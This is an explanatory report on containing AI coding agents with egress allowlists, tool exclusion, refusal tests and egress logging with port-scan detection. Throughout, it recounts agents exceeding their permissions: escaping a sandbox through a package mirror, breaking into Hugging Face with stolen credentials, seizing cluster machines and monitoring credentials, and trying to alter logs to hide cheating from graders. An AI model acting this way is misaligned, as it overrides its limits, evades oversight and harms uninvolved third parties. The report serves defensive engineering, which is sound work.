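Removing administrator rights lowered the score by 5.6 points. Adding the allowlist, the read-only file system and the other limits lowered it by only 1.8 more. The study doesn't separate the effects of these added restrictions, and with three attempts per task such a small difference is uncertain. Of the seven impossible tasks, the allowlist alone ruled out one, which needed a file available only from Hugging Face. The list included an equivalent source for every other missing host.

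Finding the equivalent took effort, and agents seldom gave up. Refused connections made up about 90% of blocked actions in the study, and runs with at least one refused connection averaged 10.5 of them. In one task, agents that could not reach the main archive for R, a statistics language, usually tried mirror after mirror until they found the package in Ubuntu's repository. The researchers ran two tasks 100 times under each of two policies, and the strictest policy roughly tripled the median cost. Almost all the increase came from agents rebuilding tools from source or hunting for substitute data.

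An operator can predict much of this damage before any agent runs. The researchers replayed each task's official solution under the strictest policy. On tasks where that solution still worked unchanged, the models' average success rate fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%. On tasks where the researchers had to write a new solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A company could test a proposed allowlist in the same way by running its own build and test scripts under it, then fix the list where they break. The study measured only how much the restrictions hindered the agents' work, not how well they would contain an agent that tried to get out.

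### What coding agents allow by default

The major vendors have chosen quite different defaults.

| Product | Default access for the agent's commands | Narrowest rule available |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, cloud | None once setup is finished | Domain, with an optional limit to reading methods |
| Codex, local | None | Host |
| Claude Code, cloud | Package registries, GitHub, cloud services and other listed domains | Domain |
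| Copilot cloud agent | GitHub's own hosts and a recommended list of package sources | Web address with path |
| GitHub agentic workflows | Basic infrastructure, such as certificates and Ubuntu packages | Domain |

OpenAI has the strictest defaults in the table. For local use, Codex in its standard mode keeps the network off until the user changes a setting, while Claude Code's local sandbox is off by default. The last row comes from GitHub's *Network Permissions*, which covers automated workflows where an AI agent does some of the steps. Two other coding tools, Cursor and the web version of Kiro, each offer three levels of access, the highest of which is the open internet. The lowest level in Kiro's *Internet Access* permits little more than work with code repositories, and Kiro recommends it for tasks that need no outside software.

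These defaults don't cover all traffic. Codex's setup scripts have full internet access, and Copilot's firewall doesn't apply to its setup steps or to attached tool servers. In Claude Code's cloud version, traffic to connected services, including tool servers, goes through Anthropic's servers and bypasses the allowlist. GitHub warns that a sophisticated attack may get past Copilot's firewall.

Anthropic handles GitHub traffic through a separate proxy, which reduces the problem in the Kimi K3 case. The proxy holds the user's real GitHub credentials, accepts uploads only to the branch the session is working on, and limits most other requests to projects attached to the session. This allows much less than a rule for github.com would, but it mainly restricts writing. The default allowlist also includes the domain that serves files from public projects, so an agent could still read a published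 answer key.

### Approvals, and lists that only grow

The usual remedy for a missing entry is to ask a person. If each of the 10.5 refusals in an affected run had been a question, an operator with 20 such runs a day would have had to answer 210, many of them repeats. Someone who answers that many questions will probably stop reading them. Approval prompts can also add permanent entries to the allowlist. Claude Code, for example, has offered an option not to ask again about a host, which saves the host in the project's settings. Choosing this option takes one keystroke, and nothing later reminds the user to remove the host.

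Copilot combines an organisation's allowlist entries with those of each repository. A repository's administrators can't delete the organisation's entries, but by default they can add their own. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) describes a setting, introduced in April, that lets an organisation prevent such additions. Blocking additions keeps the list short, but every team then has to wait for a central administrator when a build breaks, and a frustrated team may ask for the firewall to be turned off.

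Expiry makes lists shorter but requires more decisions. If each of 205 entries needed renewal every 90 days, someone would have to approve about 16 a week. There is much less work if the operator treats a registry's preset as a single entry, removes unused entries automatically, and asks a person only about the rest. Removing an entry by mistake breaks a task until someone restores it, but the operator notices the same day, whereas an unneeded entry can stay on the list for years without causing visible trouble.

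## Does leaving scanning and attack tools out of the agent's environment help?

Besides using an allowlist to limit where an agent can connect, an operator can leave scanning and attack tools out of its environment. This helps somewhat with accidents, but it won't stop a capable agent that sets out to scan, because an ordinary programming environment already contains everything a simple scan needs.

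### What the operator removes

Penetration testers look for weaknesses in systems by attacking them with the owners' permission. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026) names three of their usual tools. Nmap scans ports, Metasploit is a framework of ready-made exploits, and Burp Suite intercepts and alters web requests. Other programs, such as Hydra, try long lists of passwords against a login service.

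An operator can keep these tools from an agent in four places:

- The image, the template from which each sandbox starts, leaves them out.
- The package mirror refuses to supply them.
- The operating system withholds the privilege to craft raw packets, which the fastest scanners use.
- The command runner, the part of the harness that executes the model's shell commands, refuses commands that name them.

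Deciding which tools to leave out is harder than it looks. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), an analysis of automated penetration testing, lists more than 100 entries in the toolset of an AI security agent called CyberStrike. They include Nmap, Metasploit and Hydra, but also a common debugger and a utility that prints the readable text in a file, which programmers use for everyday work. The list also includes Trivy and Checkov, which check an operator's own software and configuration for known weaknesses. An operator who banned the whole list would lose useful defences. It makes more sense to exclude only tools whose main purpose is to probe or attack other machines over a network.

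### What raw packets add

Normally a program asks the operating system for a connection, and the operating system composes the packets. A program with the raw-packet privilege, called CAP_NET_RAW on Linux (Linux man-pages, *capabilities(7)*), can compose them itself. Such a program can write a false source address. It can also send the first packet of a handshake, note the reply and never complete the connection. Nmap's *TCP SYN (Stealth) Scan (-sS)* lists the speed of this scanning method as thousands of ports per second on a fast network.

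The privilege needed to open a raw socket is easy to withhold. Under the strictest policy in *Permission Denied*, the agent ran as an ordinary user and no program it started could gain privileges, so attempts to open a raw socket failed. The sample sandbox that Podala Narasimha proposes for Kubernetes also drops every special privilege.

Nmap still works without administrator rights. According to Nmap's *TCP Connect Scan (-sT)*, it then asks the operating system for ordinary connections, using the same system call as a web browser. Kali Linux's *Packages That Behave Differently With Non-root* notes that this scan is the default for users without those rights, so an agent might not notice the difference.

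A scanner without the raw-packet privilege mainly loses speed. With 100 connections open at a time and a one-second wait for each reply, it can still try one port on 9,000 hosts in 90 seconds. A raw-packet scanner sending 3,000 packets a second would need three seconds, but both are too fast for a person to interrupt. Limiting the sandbox to 10 simultaneous connections would stretch the slower scan to 15 minutes, which adds more delay than withholding the privilege does, but it would also slow down browsers and package installers.

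### How an agent replaces a missing tool

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that catalogues attack methods, notes that a scan using ordinary connections needs no special privileges, only routine network programming in a scripting language. Current models can easily write such a program. The operator could remove Python and every other general-purpose language from the image, but a coding agent would then be of little use.

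In the two tasks that *Permission Denied* studied most closely, the agents had mixed results when they tried to rebuild or replace what they lacked. The success rate for building a C compiler stayed at about 84% under the strictest policy, but the rate for a task involving Caffe, an old machine learning framework, fell from 90% to 29%.

Another task required a version of the SQLite database with extra testing features. The strictest policy made the system directories read-only, and the benchmark's original check failed every run under that policy because it looked for the program only in those directories. When the researchers changed the check to look in the agents' own workspace too, 81% of the runs passed, because the agents had installed the program there instead.

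A basic port scanner is much simpler than any of these programs. Excluding an exploit framework probably slows an attacker more than excluding a scanner, because the framework contains years of other people's work. But an agent that has found a particular weakness needs only the code that exploits it.

Blocking packages at the mirror has a similar limitation. The same tool may be available as an operating system package, a container image or source code, and a block on one name can miss the others. The operator can instead make the mirror default-deny, so that it supplies only packages on the project's approved dependency list. Someone then has to approve each new dependency, which is manageable for a mature project but annoying for an experimental one. Even then, an agent could write its own scanner.

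Refusing tools by name in the command runner is the weakest of the four measures. A renamed copy or a script would get past the filter, and a crude filter might block a harmless search of the documentation for "nmap". Anthropic (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose AI-assisted workflow automatically rebuilt and redeployed its toolkit when security products detected it. Unlike most agents' operators, that group wanted to evade detection, but the case suggests that a blocked tool is now easy to replace.

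Removing a tool the agent expects can also increase the risk of unauthorised probing. OpenAI found that the out-of-bounds probing its models learned in training was especially common when expected tools or internet access were missing or broken. An operator can reduce this risk by telling the agent which tools are absent and why, and by providing a limited substitute. For example, a small program that checks whether one permitted host answers on one port would cover most of what a coding agent needs from a scanner.

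### What the experiments measured

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared how many unauthorised scans the same agent runs in an ordinary development image with and without scanning tools. In the closest experiments, researchers told agents to attack simulated systems and measured how much giving them extra tools helped.

In 2025, Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University tested six models on ten simulated networks, most with 25 to 50 machines. Their toolkit, Incalmo, translates a model's plan into the commands needed to carry it out. Without Incalmo, no model completed an attack, and only one stole even a single file. With it, models fully compromised five of the networks and partly compromised four others.

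This argument for withholding tools has weakened as models have improved. *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's later finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could succeed on a minority of the networks without the custom toolkit. Anthropic still gave it a command shell and the standard open-source tools in Kali, a version of Linux for security testers. An older model with the same setup stopped before finding any targets. The comparison shows that newer models depend less on specialised help, but it does not show how they would perform on a machine with no security tools.

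In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared a GPT-5.2 agent that had only a command shell with one that also had a software layer for 38 security tools.

| Test | Shell only | Shell and tool layer |
|---|---|---|
| 104 web security tasks | 54% completed | 68% completed |
| 13 vulnerable machines | 8 fully compromised | 9 fully compromised |
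| Windows network of 5 hosts | 2 compromised | 2 compromised |

The layer helped most with the web tasks, which usually took one to three steps, and made no difference on the network, where an attack took more steps. Deng and colleagues also examined 200 failed attempts by older systems. They attributed 26% to a missing tool or incorrect command syntax, and 58% to problems with planning and keeping track of information. The web result is probably the most relevant here because a port scan is a short task, and even on the web tasks the agent with only a shell completed more than half. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of excluding tools, because the layer also added structured commands and reference material, and the agent without it could still run any security program available in its shell.

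Some software that helps agents attack is hard to exclude because programmers also need it. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) describes EnIGMA, an agent that achieved the best results of its time on 390 capture-the-flag challenges. Its main additions were a debugger and a program that keeps a network connection open.

General-purpose coding agents have also become good at these exercises. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Code with two 4.6-generation models solved every challenge they gave it in under an hour, with little guidance. In an earlier study, people with AI help had almost never solved the harder ones. The experiment did not vary the tools on the machine, but it is a good reason not to assume that an agent sold for programming is harmless.

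The 2026 incidents provide little support for leaving out tools as a main defence. Anthropic does not say what program its research model used to scan roughly 9,000 targets. In the break-ins it reported in July, the models used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords and services that required no login, and many such attacks need only an ordinary web client. Leaving Nmap out of the image would not have stopped Mythos 5 from publishing its malicious package through a public registry, or the agent in AISI's test from using invented identities to pressure a software maintainer.

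### What exclusion still achieves

The clearest benefit is probably fewer accidents. If a coding agent can't reach a test database and Nmap is installed, it may scan the whole office network to find out why, when a single connection attempt would have been enough. Without a familiar scanner, it is more likely to try the simple check first. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, but most coding projects lose nothing when the operator leaves scanners out.

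Leaving these tools out also makes suspicious behaviour easier to recognise. An operator can't infer anything from the presence of a scanner that comes with every image, but a coding agent that requests one from the mirror, or writes a script to contact thousands of addresses, is doing something few coding tasks require. The mirror should therefore send an alert when it refuses such a package. If it only reports that the package doesn't exist, the agent can try another method without anyone noticing. For the same reason, a name filter in the command runner may be more useful for raising alerts than for blocking commands.

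Finally, an operator can show later which programs the agent started with if it keeps the sandbox image and its digest, a fingerprint of the image's exact contents. Podala Narasimha's sample sandbox identifies its image by such a digest. This record could help after a complaint, particularly in countries where making or possessing hacking tools can be an offence. It would be less persuasive if the operator's own mirror had supplied a scanner on request.

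### Agents that need these tools

When a company uses an agent to test its own defences, the agent has to scan for services and try to exploit them. Without proper tools, it would waste time writing worse ones. The company should build a separate image with these tools and leave the ordinary one as it is.

| | Coding agent | Security-testing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning and attack tools | None | Those the test requires |
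| Raw packets | Withheld | Allowed if the scan needs them |
| Destinations | Package mirror and other approved services | Named targets, until the test ends |
| Identity | Its own account | A different account and source address |

CyberStrike already divides its tools by role. Its default role gets the full set, while the role for capture-the-flag exercises gets about 20 tools. But these include one for running shell commands and another for running Python scripts, so the smaller set restricts the agent less than it might appear.

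Limiting which addresses an agent can reach matters more than limiting its tools. Some agents in AISI's test targeted outside systems even though the prompt named the networks to attack, so the operator should put the permitted targets in the firewall's rules as well as in the prompt. A web proxy can't carry raw packets, so a security-testing agent that uses them needs a direct route, and the firewall has to restrict that route to the agreed addresses. Someone should check the addresses again just before the test, in case one now belongs to someone else.

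Podala Narasimha recommends a separate identity for every agent and permissions that depend on the task, not on the agent product. Here, that means the coding agent's account must not be able to start the security-testing image, or it could get the excluded tools from there. If security tests run from a separate source address, the target's owner can recognise the agreed test, and the operator's staff can treat a scan from any other address as an incident.

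## How does default-deny egress fail?

In 2026 default-deny egress failed in four different ways, and a remedy for one often does nothing about the others.

| Failure | Case | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody applied the rule | Six sandboxes in Amazon's Sandman service | Test refusals before each run |
| A permitted service became an indirect path to the internet | OpenAI's package mirror | Offer fewer services and limit what each can reach |
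| The agent took over a machine that enforces the rule | OpenAI's research cluster | Put the boundary out of the agent's reach, in more than one layer |
| The prompt described isolation that the network did not provide | Anthropic's tests in Irregular's environments | Check the statement before giving it to the agent |

An allowlist entry that was too broad from the start, like the one for GitHub in the Kimi K3 case, is a separate problem because the controls work as the operator configured them.

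### A label without a rule

Sandman labels the sandboxes that should have no outbound access. In October 2026, *Sandman* reported a live check of six sandboxes with this label, and all six could reach the internet. Only a modified version of the software installed the blocking rule, and the version that created these six just attached the label. The mistake did little harm because the sandboxes were running stored solutions to check the grading system, not an agent's commands.

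The 2,540 labelled sandboxes already running did have the rule, so a spot check could easily have missed the six without it. The chance that a random sample of ten from the 2,546 would include at least one of the six was about 1 − (2540 ÷ 2546)¹⁰, or 2%.

Amazon changed the software so that it attaches the label only if it also installs the rule. This fixes the known fault, but an installed rule can still be wrong. Trying a forbidden connection from inside the sandbox tests for this directly.

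### Testing that refusals hold

Sandman now runs a small program inside each grading sandbox to compare the sandbox's actual settings, including outbound access, with the declared ones. In one validation, all 789 sandboxes that the system handed over passed this check. In a larger set of readings, however, 116 readings from 85 sandboxes showed a memory limit that differed from the declared one. The tests in *Permission Denied* worked on the same principle.

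An operator can write a similar test in an afternoon. It should run under the agent's own user account, after setup has finished and before the agent's first command, because the permissions may differ at other times. A reasonable minimum would be:

| Attempt from inside the sandbox | Required result | What a wrong result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Connect to an outside test server by numeric address | Refused | Missing firewall rule |
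| Request the test server by name through the proxy | Refused | Allowlist too broad or not loaded |
| Contact the cloud metadata address | Refused | Internal addresses exempt from the rules |
| Ask the package mirror to fetch a file from the test server | Refused | Mirror usable as a relay |
| Install one permitted package | Works | Network or test broken |

The test server should belong to the operator, so that the test sends no traffic to third parties and the operator can check the server's log to see whether anything arrived. The log is better evidence than an error message in the sandbox. Someone also has to confirm that the server is reachable from an ordinary machine, because an outage could be mistaken for a blocked connection. If the sandbox fails any test, the operator should discard it and not start the agent.

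These tests cover only the routes someone thought of. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company had tested and validated its sandbox before agents escaped from it. On 6 July, just after OpenAI rebuilt its package mirror, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the mirror failed. Agents got through by another method about 35 hours later. The test in the table would probably have passed on 6 July, and the result would have been correct for the routes tested.

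### The package mirror at OpenAI

OpenAI's sandboxes gave agents an ordinary working computer, while separate controls limited network access. In the ExploitGym tests, agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal package mirror. The mirror ran JFrog's Artifactory and had its own internet access so that it could download packages.

Agents first got online through the mirror on 26 May, during training, and gained administrator rights over it in late June. Their activity caused the mirror to fail on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, removed a credential that many sandboxes had shared, and blocked the weak points it knew about. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. They had exploited previously unknown flaws in the mirror to make it send requests on their behalf. JFrog has confirmed that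 such flaws existed in self-hosted installations and has released fixes.

The clearest evidence of which control failed comes from 9 July, when an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet directly. OpenAI says its outbound controls refused the connection, and the agent then went through the mirror. The network rule blocked the direct connection even though the agent had administrator rights on its own machine, but the rule had to let the agent contact the mirror, which was allowed to contact the outside world.

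The mirror also connected agents that were supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. As METR understands it, Artifactory was not designed to keep its users' activity separate. An agent that found a way out could therefore share it with the others.

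OpenAI had seen a different indirect path in an unrelated set of runs in May. Those agents were allowed to read the web through a cache that OpenAI controlled. They used the cache, along with access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, to set up a small relay on Hugging Face's hosting service. They sent a Google search through the relay within five minutes of setting it up. OpenAI reports no flaw in the cache itself. The cache evidently passed on requests that create things as well as requests that read them, so limiting the request methods it accepted might have been enough to stop this.

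### What the agents reached

Once online in July, the agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks, which many of them could not solve. Between 10 and 13 July, they used exposed user credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to break in. They ran commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets and gained full control of at least one production machine. They also obtained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running their first command on a single server to controlling parts of several clusters in less than 13 hours. The agents also altered a private repository and proposed a code change, but nobody merged or released the change.

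Some of this traffic went through third parties' accounts. Modal's technology chief told Reuters, in a statement that Willison reproduces, that a customer of the cloud computing company had published an application that let anyone run code without logging in. The agents took over the application's container and used it to forward requests. Systems that received those requests would have seen the container's address instead of OpenAI's. Later the agents used a stolen key to join the same container to Hugging Face's private network, which got them past the network restrictions around Hugging Face's source code.

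The agents also used someone's account on a package-hosting platform that OpenAI does not name to store stolen credentials and attack files. They only read from two other accounts, according to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*. Although OpenAI found no evidence of wider damage at the package-hosting platform and Modal says its own isolation held, the agents had involved the account owners in an attack without their knowledge.

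Most of this account comes from OpenAI, which hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. JFrog's statement supports the part about the mirror. METR's researchers saw over a thousand transcripts, but they focused on 7 to 13 July and did not check OpenAI's report. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that they also relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, including one that had taken part in the hack. The number of agents involved is therefore less certain than the list of systems they entered.

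### Control of the machines that enforce the rule

On 19 July, agents went further into OpenAI's own network. OpenAI treats this as separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Agents that could already run commands in a container belonging to the mirror used a publicly known Linux kernel flaw to take over the machine hosting it. That day, agents also became administrators of the cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

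With these rights, agents created load balancers, which accept traffic from the internet and pass it to internal machines. This may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's research infrastructure to outsiders. The allowlist then offered little protection, because the agents could open new routes that bypassed the existing firewall.

At the time of the refusal on 9 July, an agent controlled only its own virtual machine, and the outbound controls were elsewhere. By the takeover on 19 July, agents had rights over the system that creates machines and network connections. An operator should therefore check which accounts can change the egress rules, and whether an agent can reach any machine that holds those accounts' credentials.

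Sandman faces a similar risk. The agent's container cannot reach Sandman's rules, but it shares a kernel with the host, so an agent that exploited a kernel flaw might be able to remove them. *Sandman* does not claim to protect against a malicious neighbour on the same machine. Running each sandbox in its own virtual machine would help, but on Amazon's cloud that requires whole physical servers or nested virtual machines.

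### Isolation that exists only in the prompt

Instructions in a prompt cannot block network traffic. Anthropic told its models that they were offline, but Irregular's machines were online, and the false statement gave the models a reason to treat real systems as simulated. An accurate prompt would have removed that reason, but it would not have closed the connection.

The operator can avoid the problem by basing the statement on the results of the refusal test. If the test finds an open route, the run should not start. If it finds none, the operator can list in the prompt the services the agent may use and state that everything else is out of bounds. That statement remains true even if a route opens later.

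People, like the models, can wrongly conclude that an environment has no route out. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's first statement on the intrusion, which called the test environment "highly isolated" and mentioned the package service in the same sentence. Anyone who reads only the first part of such a description may miss the route that the operator considers safe.

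### OpenAI's network changes

On 20 July, OpenAI initially denied all outbound access to workloads in the research environment. It blocked the package mirror and later removed it altogether. It also required every workload there to run in a small virtual machine, and prevented the creation of load balancers that face the internet. Its August report sets out four longer-term changes to the network:

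- Workloads can reach only a short list of approved destinations, and OpenAI is closing alternative routes through shared services, cloud infrastructure and private links.
- High-risk or untrusted workloads get no internet access, whether direct or through another system. They may use only a service that supplies cached internet content, where a particular workflow needs it.
- Two separate layers isolate these workloads, one at the sandbox and one in the cluster's infrastructure.
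- Gateways and independent firewalls enforce the limits, and further controls are meant to stop a workload or a compromised service from altering its own boundary or creating a new route.

Two layers help a great deal if they fail independently. If each had a 1% chance of failing during a run, both would fail in one run out of 10,000. But they would not have been independent in July, because both would have permitted traffic to the mirror, which agents needed to install software. The flaws in the mirror would therefore have defeated both layers at once.

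The change to supporting services is therefore more relevant. OpenAI now aims for a network in which compromising one such service does not by itself give access to the internet. For a package mirror, this would mean denying the mirror's own outbound traffic by default and allowing it to contact only a few registries. Even that would leave gaps, because the mirror's allowlist might well include a site like the package-hosting platform where the agents stored their files.

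The cached service is still a permitted service. It is much safer than the old mirror if it serves only stored copies, but OpenAI lets some lower-risk workloads fetch live pages through it, case by case. The relay that agents built through the earlier web cache in May shows what can happen if such a service also forwards write requests.

OpenAI is also building tools that use its own models to attack these boundaries continuously. The tools could find flaws that a fixed list of refusal tests would miss, and they would detect a route reopened by a later network change. They need their own containment because they are designed to search for ways out.

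### Bad engineering, or a risk in any permitted service?

Many security specialists think OpenAI simply built a poor sandbox. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face rogue AI agent attack*, solomonh quotes Jake Williams as saying that an escaped model may just mean "you failed to build the sandbox correctly, so of course it escaped."

Jason Keirstead, the technology chief of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents' access to a caching proxy was entirely unnecessary. In his design, an agent asks a person or another agent to put a package in a read-only location. The requesting agent can then read the files without connecting to a server it could exploit. For high-security tests, he would add a data diode, hardware that lets data through in only one direction. A port scan could not work across one because the scanner would never receive a reply.

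Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology would also go further than OpenAI did. Gold reports in *What went wrong* that Ji told CNN engineers might have to travel to a data centre and plug into the test network there. Ji also wants companies to be able to cut off a model's network access by hand.

Several details support these critics. Agents had gained administrator rights over the mirror in June, and OpenAI put a repaired copy back into service within days. According to ToolsLib's (2026) summary, JFrog's release notes link the critical combination of flaws to a setting that allows access without a login. The setting is off by default, and JFrog advises against it in production. OpenAI's timeline mentions anonymous access to its mirror several times, so the setting was probably on. The kernel flaw that agents used on 19 July was already public, which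 suggests an update could have fixed it.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, told Axios that concentrating only on secure test environments is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for holes if they have the same motives. She wants common standards for training that would remove models' motive to cheat. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* argues that agents are already good at combining several flaws into one route, so an operator can't dismiss a flaw just because it looks harmless alone.

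Artifactory's later history supports this view. ToolsLib lists eight flaws that JFrog fixed after OpenAI's report. In early September, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) warned of another flaw, which attackers were reportedly already using. It affected even the version with the July fixes, so an operator who had updated promptly in July was exposed again about a month later, through a service that its agents needed every day.

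The critics have the better argument about the July intrusion. Agents escaped through a service that had its own internet access, and when one of them tried to connect directly, the connection was refused. Nothing in the published record shows an agent crossing a network boundary with no service on the other side. OpenAI's decision to remove the mirror also suggests it was less essential than it had seemed.

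But ordinary engineering is enough only if the operator can do without live services. Read-only packages work well for a test whose software can be listed in advance, but much less well for a coding agent, which may find halfway through a task that it needs another library. An operator who keeps a mirror for such an agent should plan for the possibility that the agent may gain control of the mirror, by limiting the mirror's own connections, turning off unused features, giving unrelated projects separate copies, and installing updates quickly.

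The risk depends partly on how many agents an operator runs. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with hacking safeguards switched off, and a single success was enough for all of them. An operator with only a few agents faces less risk, but should still review its permitted services whenever it switches to a more capable model.

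## What should egress logs record, and how soon can they reveal a scan?

An egress log records the outbound connections that an environment attempted, including those its rules refused. Refusal tests cover only the routes somebody thought of, but a log can also reveal traffic on a route nobody knew about. The log should let the operator trace a stranger's complaint to one run, perhaps months later, and raise an alarm while a scan is still under way.

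### The fields of an entry

This example continues the earlier connection from a container to a stranger's web server, with an invented run, process and rule.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Time in UTC | 14:03:07.412 | Match the stranger's log |
| Run and agent | Run 4821, coding agent | Find the task and the person responsible |
| Process | python3, from tool call 212 | Find the command |
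| Source before translation | 172.17.0.2, port 51514 | Identify the container |
| Source after translation | 203.0.113.10, port 40022 | Match what the stranger saw |
| Destination | 198.51.100.7, port 443, TCP | Identify the machine contacted |
| Name requested | files.example.org | Tell apart sites that share an address |
| Verdict and outcome | Permitted, connected | Detect scans |
| Rule matched | Entry 17, `*.example.org`, list of 7 December | Find the rule to fix |
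| Bytes sent and received | 2,140 and 18,300 | Detect uploads |

No single device has all these fields. The gateway can log the port it assigned, the proxy can log the requested name, and the sandbox's host can log which run owned the container. The operator has to combine these records, so the devices' clocks must agree. The process is the least reliable field, because an agent with administrator rights in its sandbox can rename a program or tamper with the software that reports on it.

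The verdict is the operator's decision, while the outcome depends on the machine at the other end. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) used logs that marked each attempt as successful, rejected or unanswered, and a scan produces many rejected and unanswered attempts. The rule in the example is a pattern that permits every site under example.org, probably more than the task needed. Since allowlist entries expire, the log must also record the list's version.

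Byte counts help distinguish a port scan, which sends a little data to many machines, from an upload, which may send a lot to one. AISI discovered its July incident when its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving a test system.

### From a complaint to a single run

Suppose the stranger complains about a connection from 203.0.113.10, port 40022, at 14:03:07 UTC. The operator can trace it in three steps:

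1. The gateway's record shows that port 40022 belonged at that second to 10.0.0.5, port 51514.
2. The record on that host shows that the connection came from the container at 172.17.0.2.
3. The sandbox service's record shows that run 4821 used this container from 13:40 to 15:10.

The operator can then open the run's transcript at tool call 212 and read the command.

If the stranger's log has no source port, the operator can still search for connections to 198.51.100.7 in that second. This will identify the run if only one contacted the server. But if the server belongs to a popular code-hosting site, a dozen of the operator's forty containers might have connected to it in the same second, and the operator couldn't tell from the complaint which one was responsible.

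An inaccurate clock can be worse than a missing port, because gateways reuse ports and a complaint with a timestamp two minutes off may lead to the wrong run. Checking that the run also contacted the scanned address would catch most such mistakes. If the traffic went through a forward proxy, the proxy has to record both the sandbox's port and the port of its own outgoing connection, or the operator can't trace the connection back to the sandbox.

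The Hugging Face break-in shows how hard tracing can be. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's own agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and it said its investigation had found the hostname of OpenAI's package mirror.

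A hostname like this identifies the company but not the run. To identify the run, the operator needs the mirror's own log and a different credential for each run. Until early July, many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential for the mirror, so it could not be used to tell which workload had made a request.

### Where to keep the log, and for how long

The log should be on a machine that the agent cannot reach, and devices outside the sandbox should send entries there as they write them. The account that adds entries should be unable to change or delete them. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. None of the attempts it observed affected the logs that graders and monitors ultimately see. But on 19 July, agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, so the log's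 credentials need protection too.

Anthropic found its April incidents on 24 July and its January incident in August. A log that kept entries for 90 days might have lost the earliest April run and would have lost the January one. Keeping basic connection records for at least a year seems sensible. At 500 bytes an entry, a million connections a day take up about 180 gigabytes a year, which is cheap to store.

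Keeping logs for a long time creates a privacy problem. The domain names an agent requests can reveal what an employee or customer asked it to look up, and full web addresses sometimes contain access tokens. An operator could keep domain names and byte counts for a year, delete full web addresses after a few weeks, and never store page contents. Jung and colleagues studied logs with anonymised addresses and asked the two sites to check a host's identity only when necessary. An operator can likewise run its scan detection on coded entries and let only a few people reverse the codes after a complaint or an alert.

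### Detecting a scan from a few failures

A scanner usually doesn't know which machines exist or which services they run, so its connections fail much more often than a normal user's. Jung and colleagues built a test on this difference. It considers only the first attempt to reach each new destination, and after each attempt it updates a likelihood ratio:

ratio = P(outcomes so far, if scanning) ÷ P(outcomes so far, if normal)

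They assumed that 80% of first contacts succeed for a normal host and 20% for a scanner. A failure is therefore four times as likely for a scanner as for a normal host (0.8 against 0.2), so each failure multiplies the ratio by 4 and each success divides it by 4.

The test raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 0.99 ÷ 0.01 = 99, where 0.99 is the share of scanners it should catch and 0.01 the share of normal hosts it may wrongly accuse. It clears the host if the ratio falls to 1/99. Three failures in a row give 4³ = 64, which is not enough, but four give 4⁴ = 256. If one attempt succeeds along the way, the alarm takes two more attempts:

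| New destination | Outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| First | Failed | 4 |
| Second | Failed | 16 |
| Third | Connected | 4 |
| Fourth | Failed | 16 |
| Fifth | Failed | 64 |
| Sixth | Failed | 256, alarm |

Jung and colleagues tried the test on a day of traffic from each of two research laboratories, one with about 6,000 computers and one with about 200. It caught all 129 scanners that the laboratories' existing system had flagged, on average after a scanner had contacted about four addresses. The existing system had needed about 21 at the larger laboratory and 36 at the smaller one.

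The test also flagged hundreds of hosts that the existing system had missed, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers decided which of them were probably scanners by looking at the share of failed connections, which the test also measures. They describe this argument as nearly circular.

The original test is meant to detect outsiders probing a network, but an operator can apply it to its own runs by treating each one as a possible scanner. Jung, Schechter and Berger (2004) developed a related test that uses first contacts to find worms, which are malicious programs that scan for more machines to infect.

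The alarm can come early in a scan. An agent making 100 attempts a second makes its first four in 0.03 seconds. If no machine replies and the detector waits one second before counting a failure, the alarm comes after about 1.03 seconds, when the agent has tried roughly 100 of the 9,000 hosts in the earlier example. If a default-deny firewall blocks the attempts and records each refusal immediately, the alarm can come at the fourth attempt, before any packet has left the network.

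### False alarms

In this example, a normal host causes a false alarm if its failures outnumber its successes by four before its successes lead by four. The probability is 1 ÷ (1 + 4⁴) = 1/257, or about 0.4%. False alarms can still outnumber real scans, because scans are rare. Irregular puts its incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. If one of an operator's 10,000 runs scanned and the detector tested each run once, it would raise about 39 false alarms for the one real scan.

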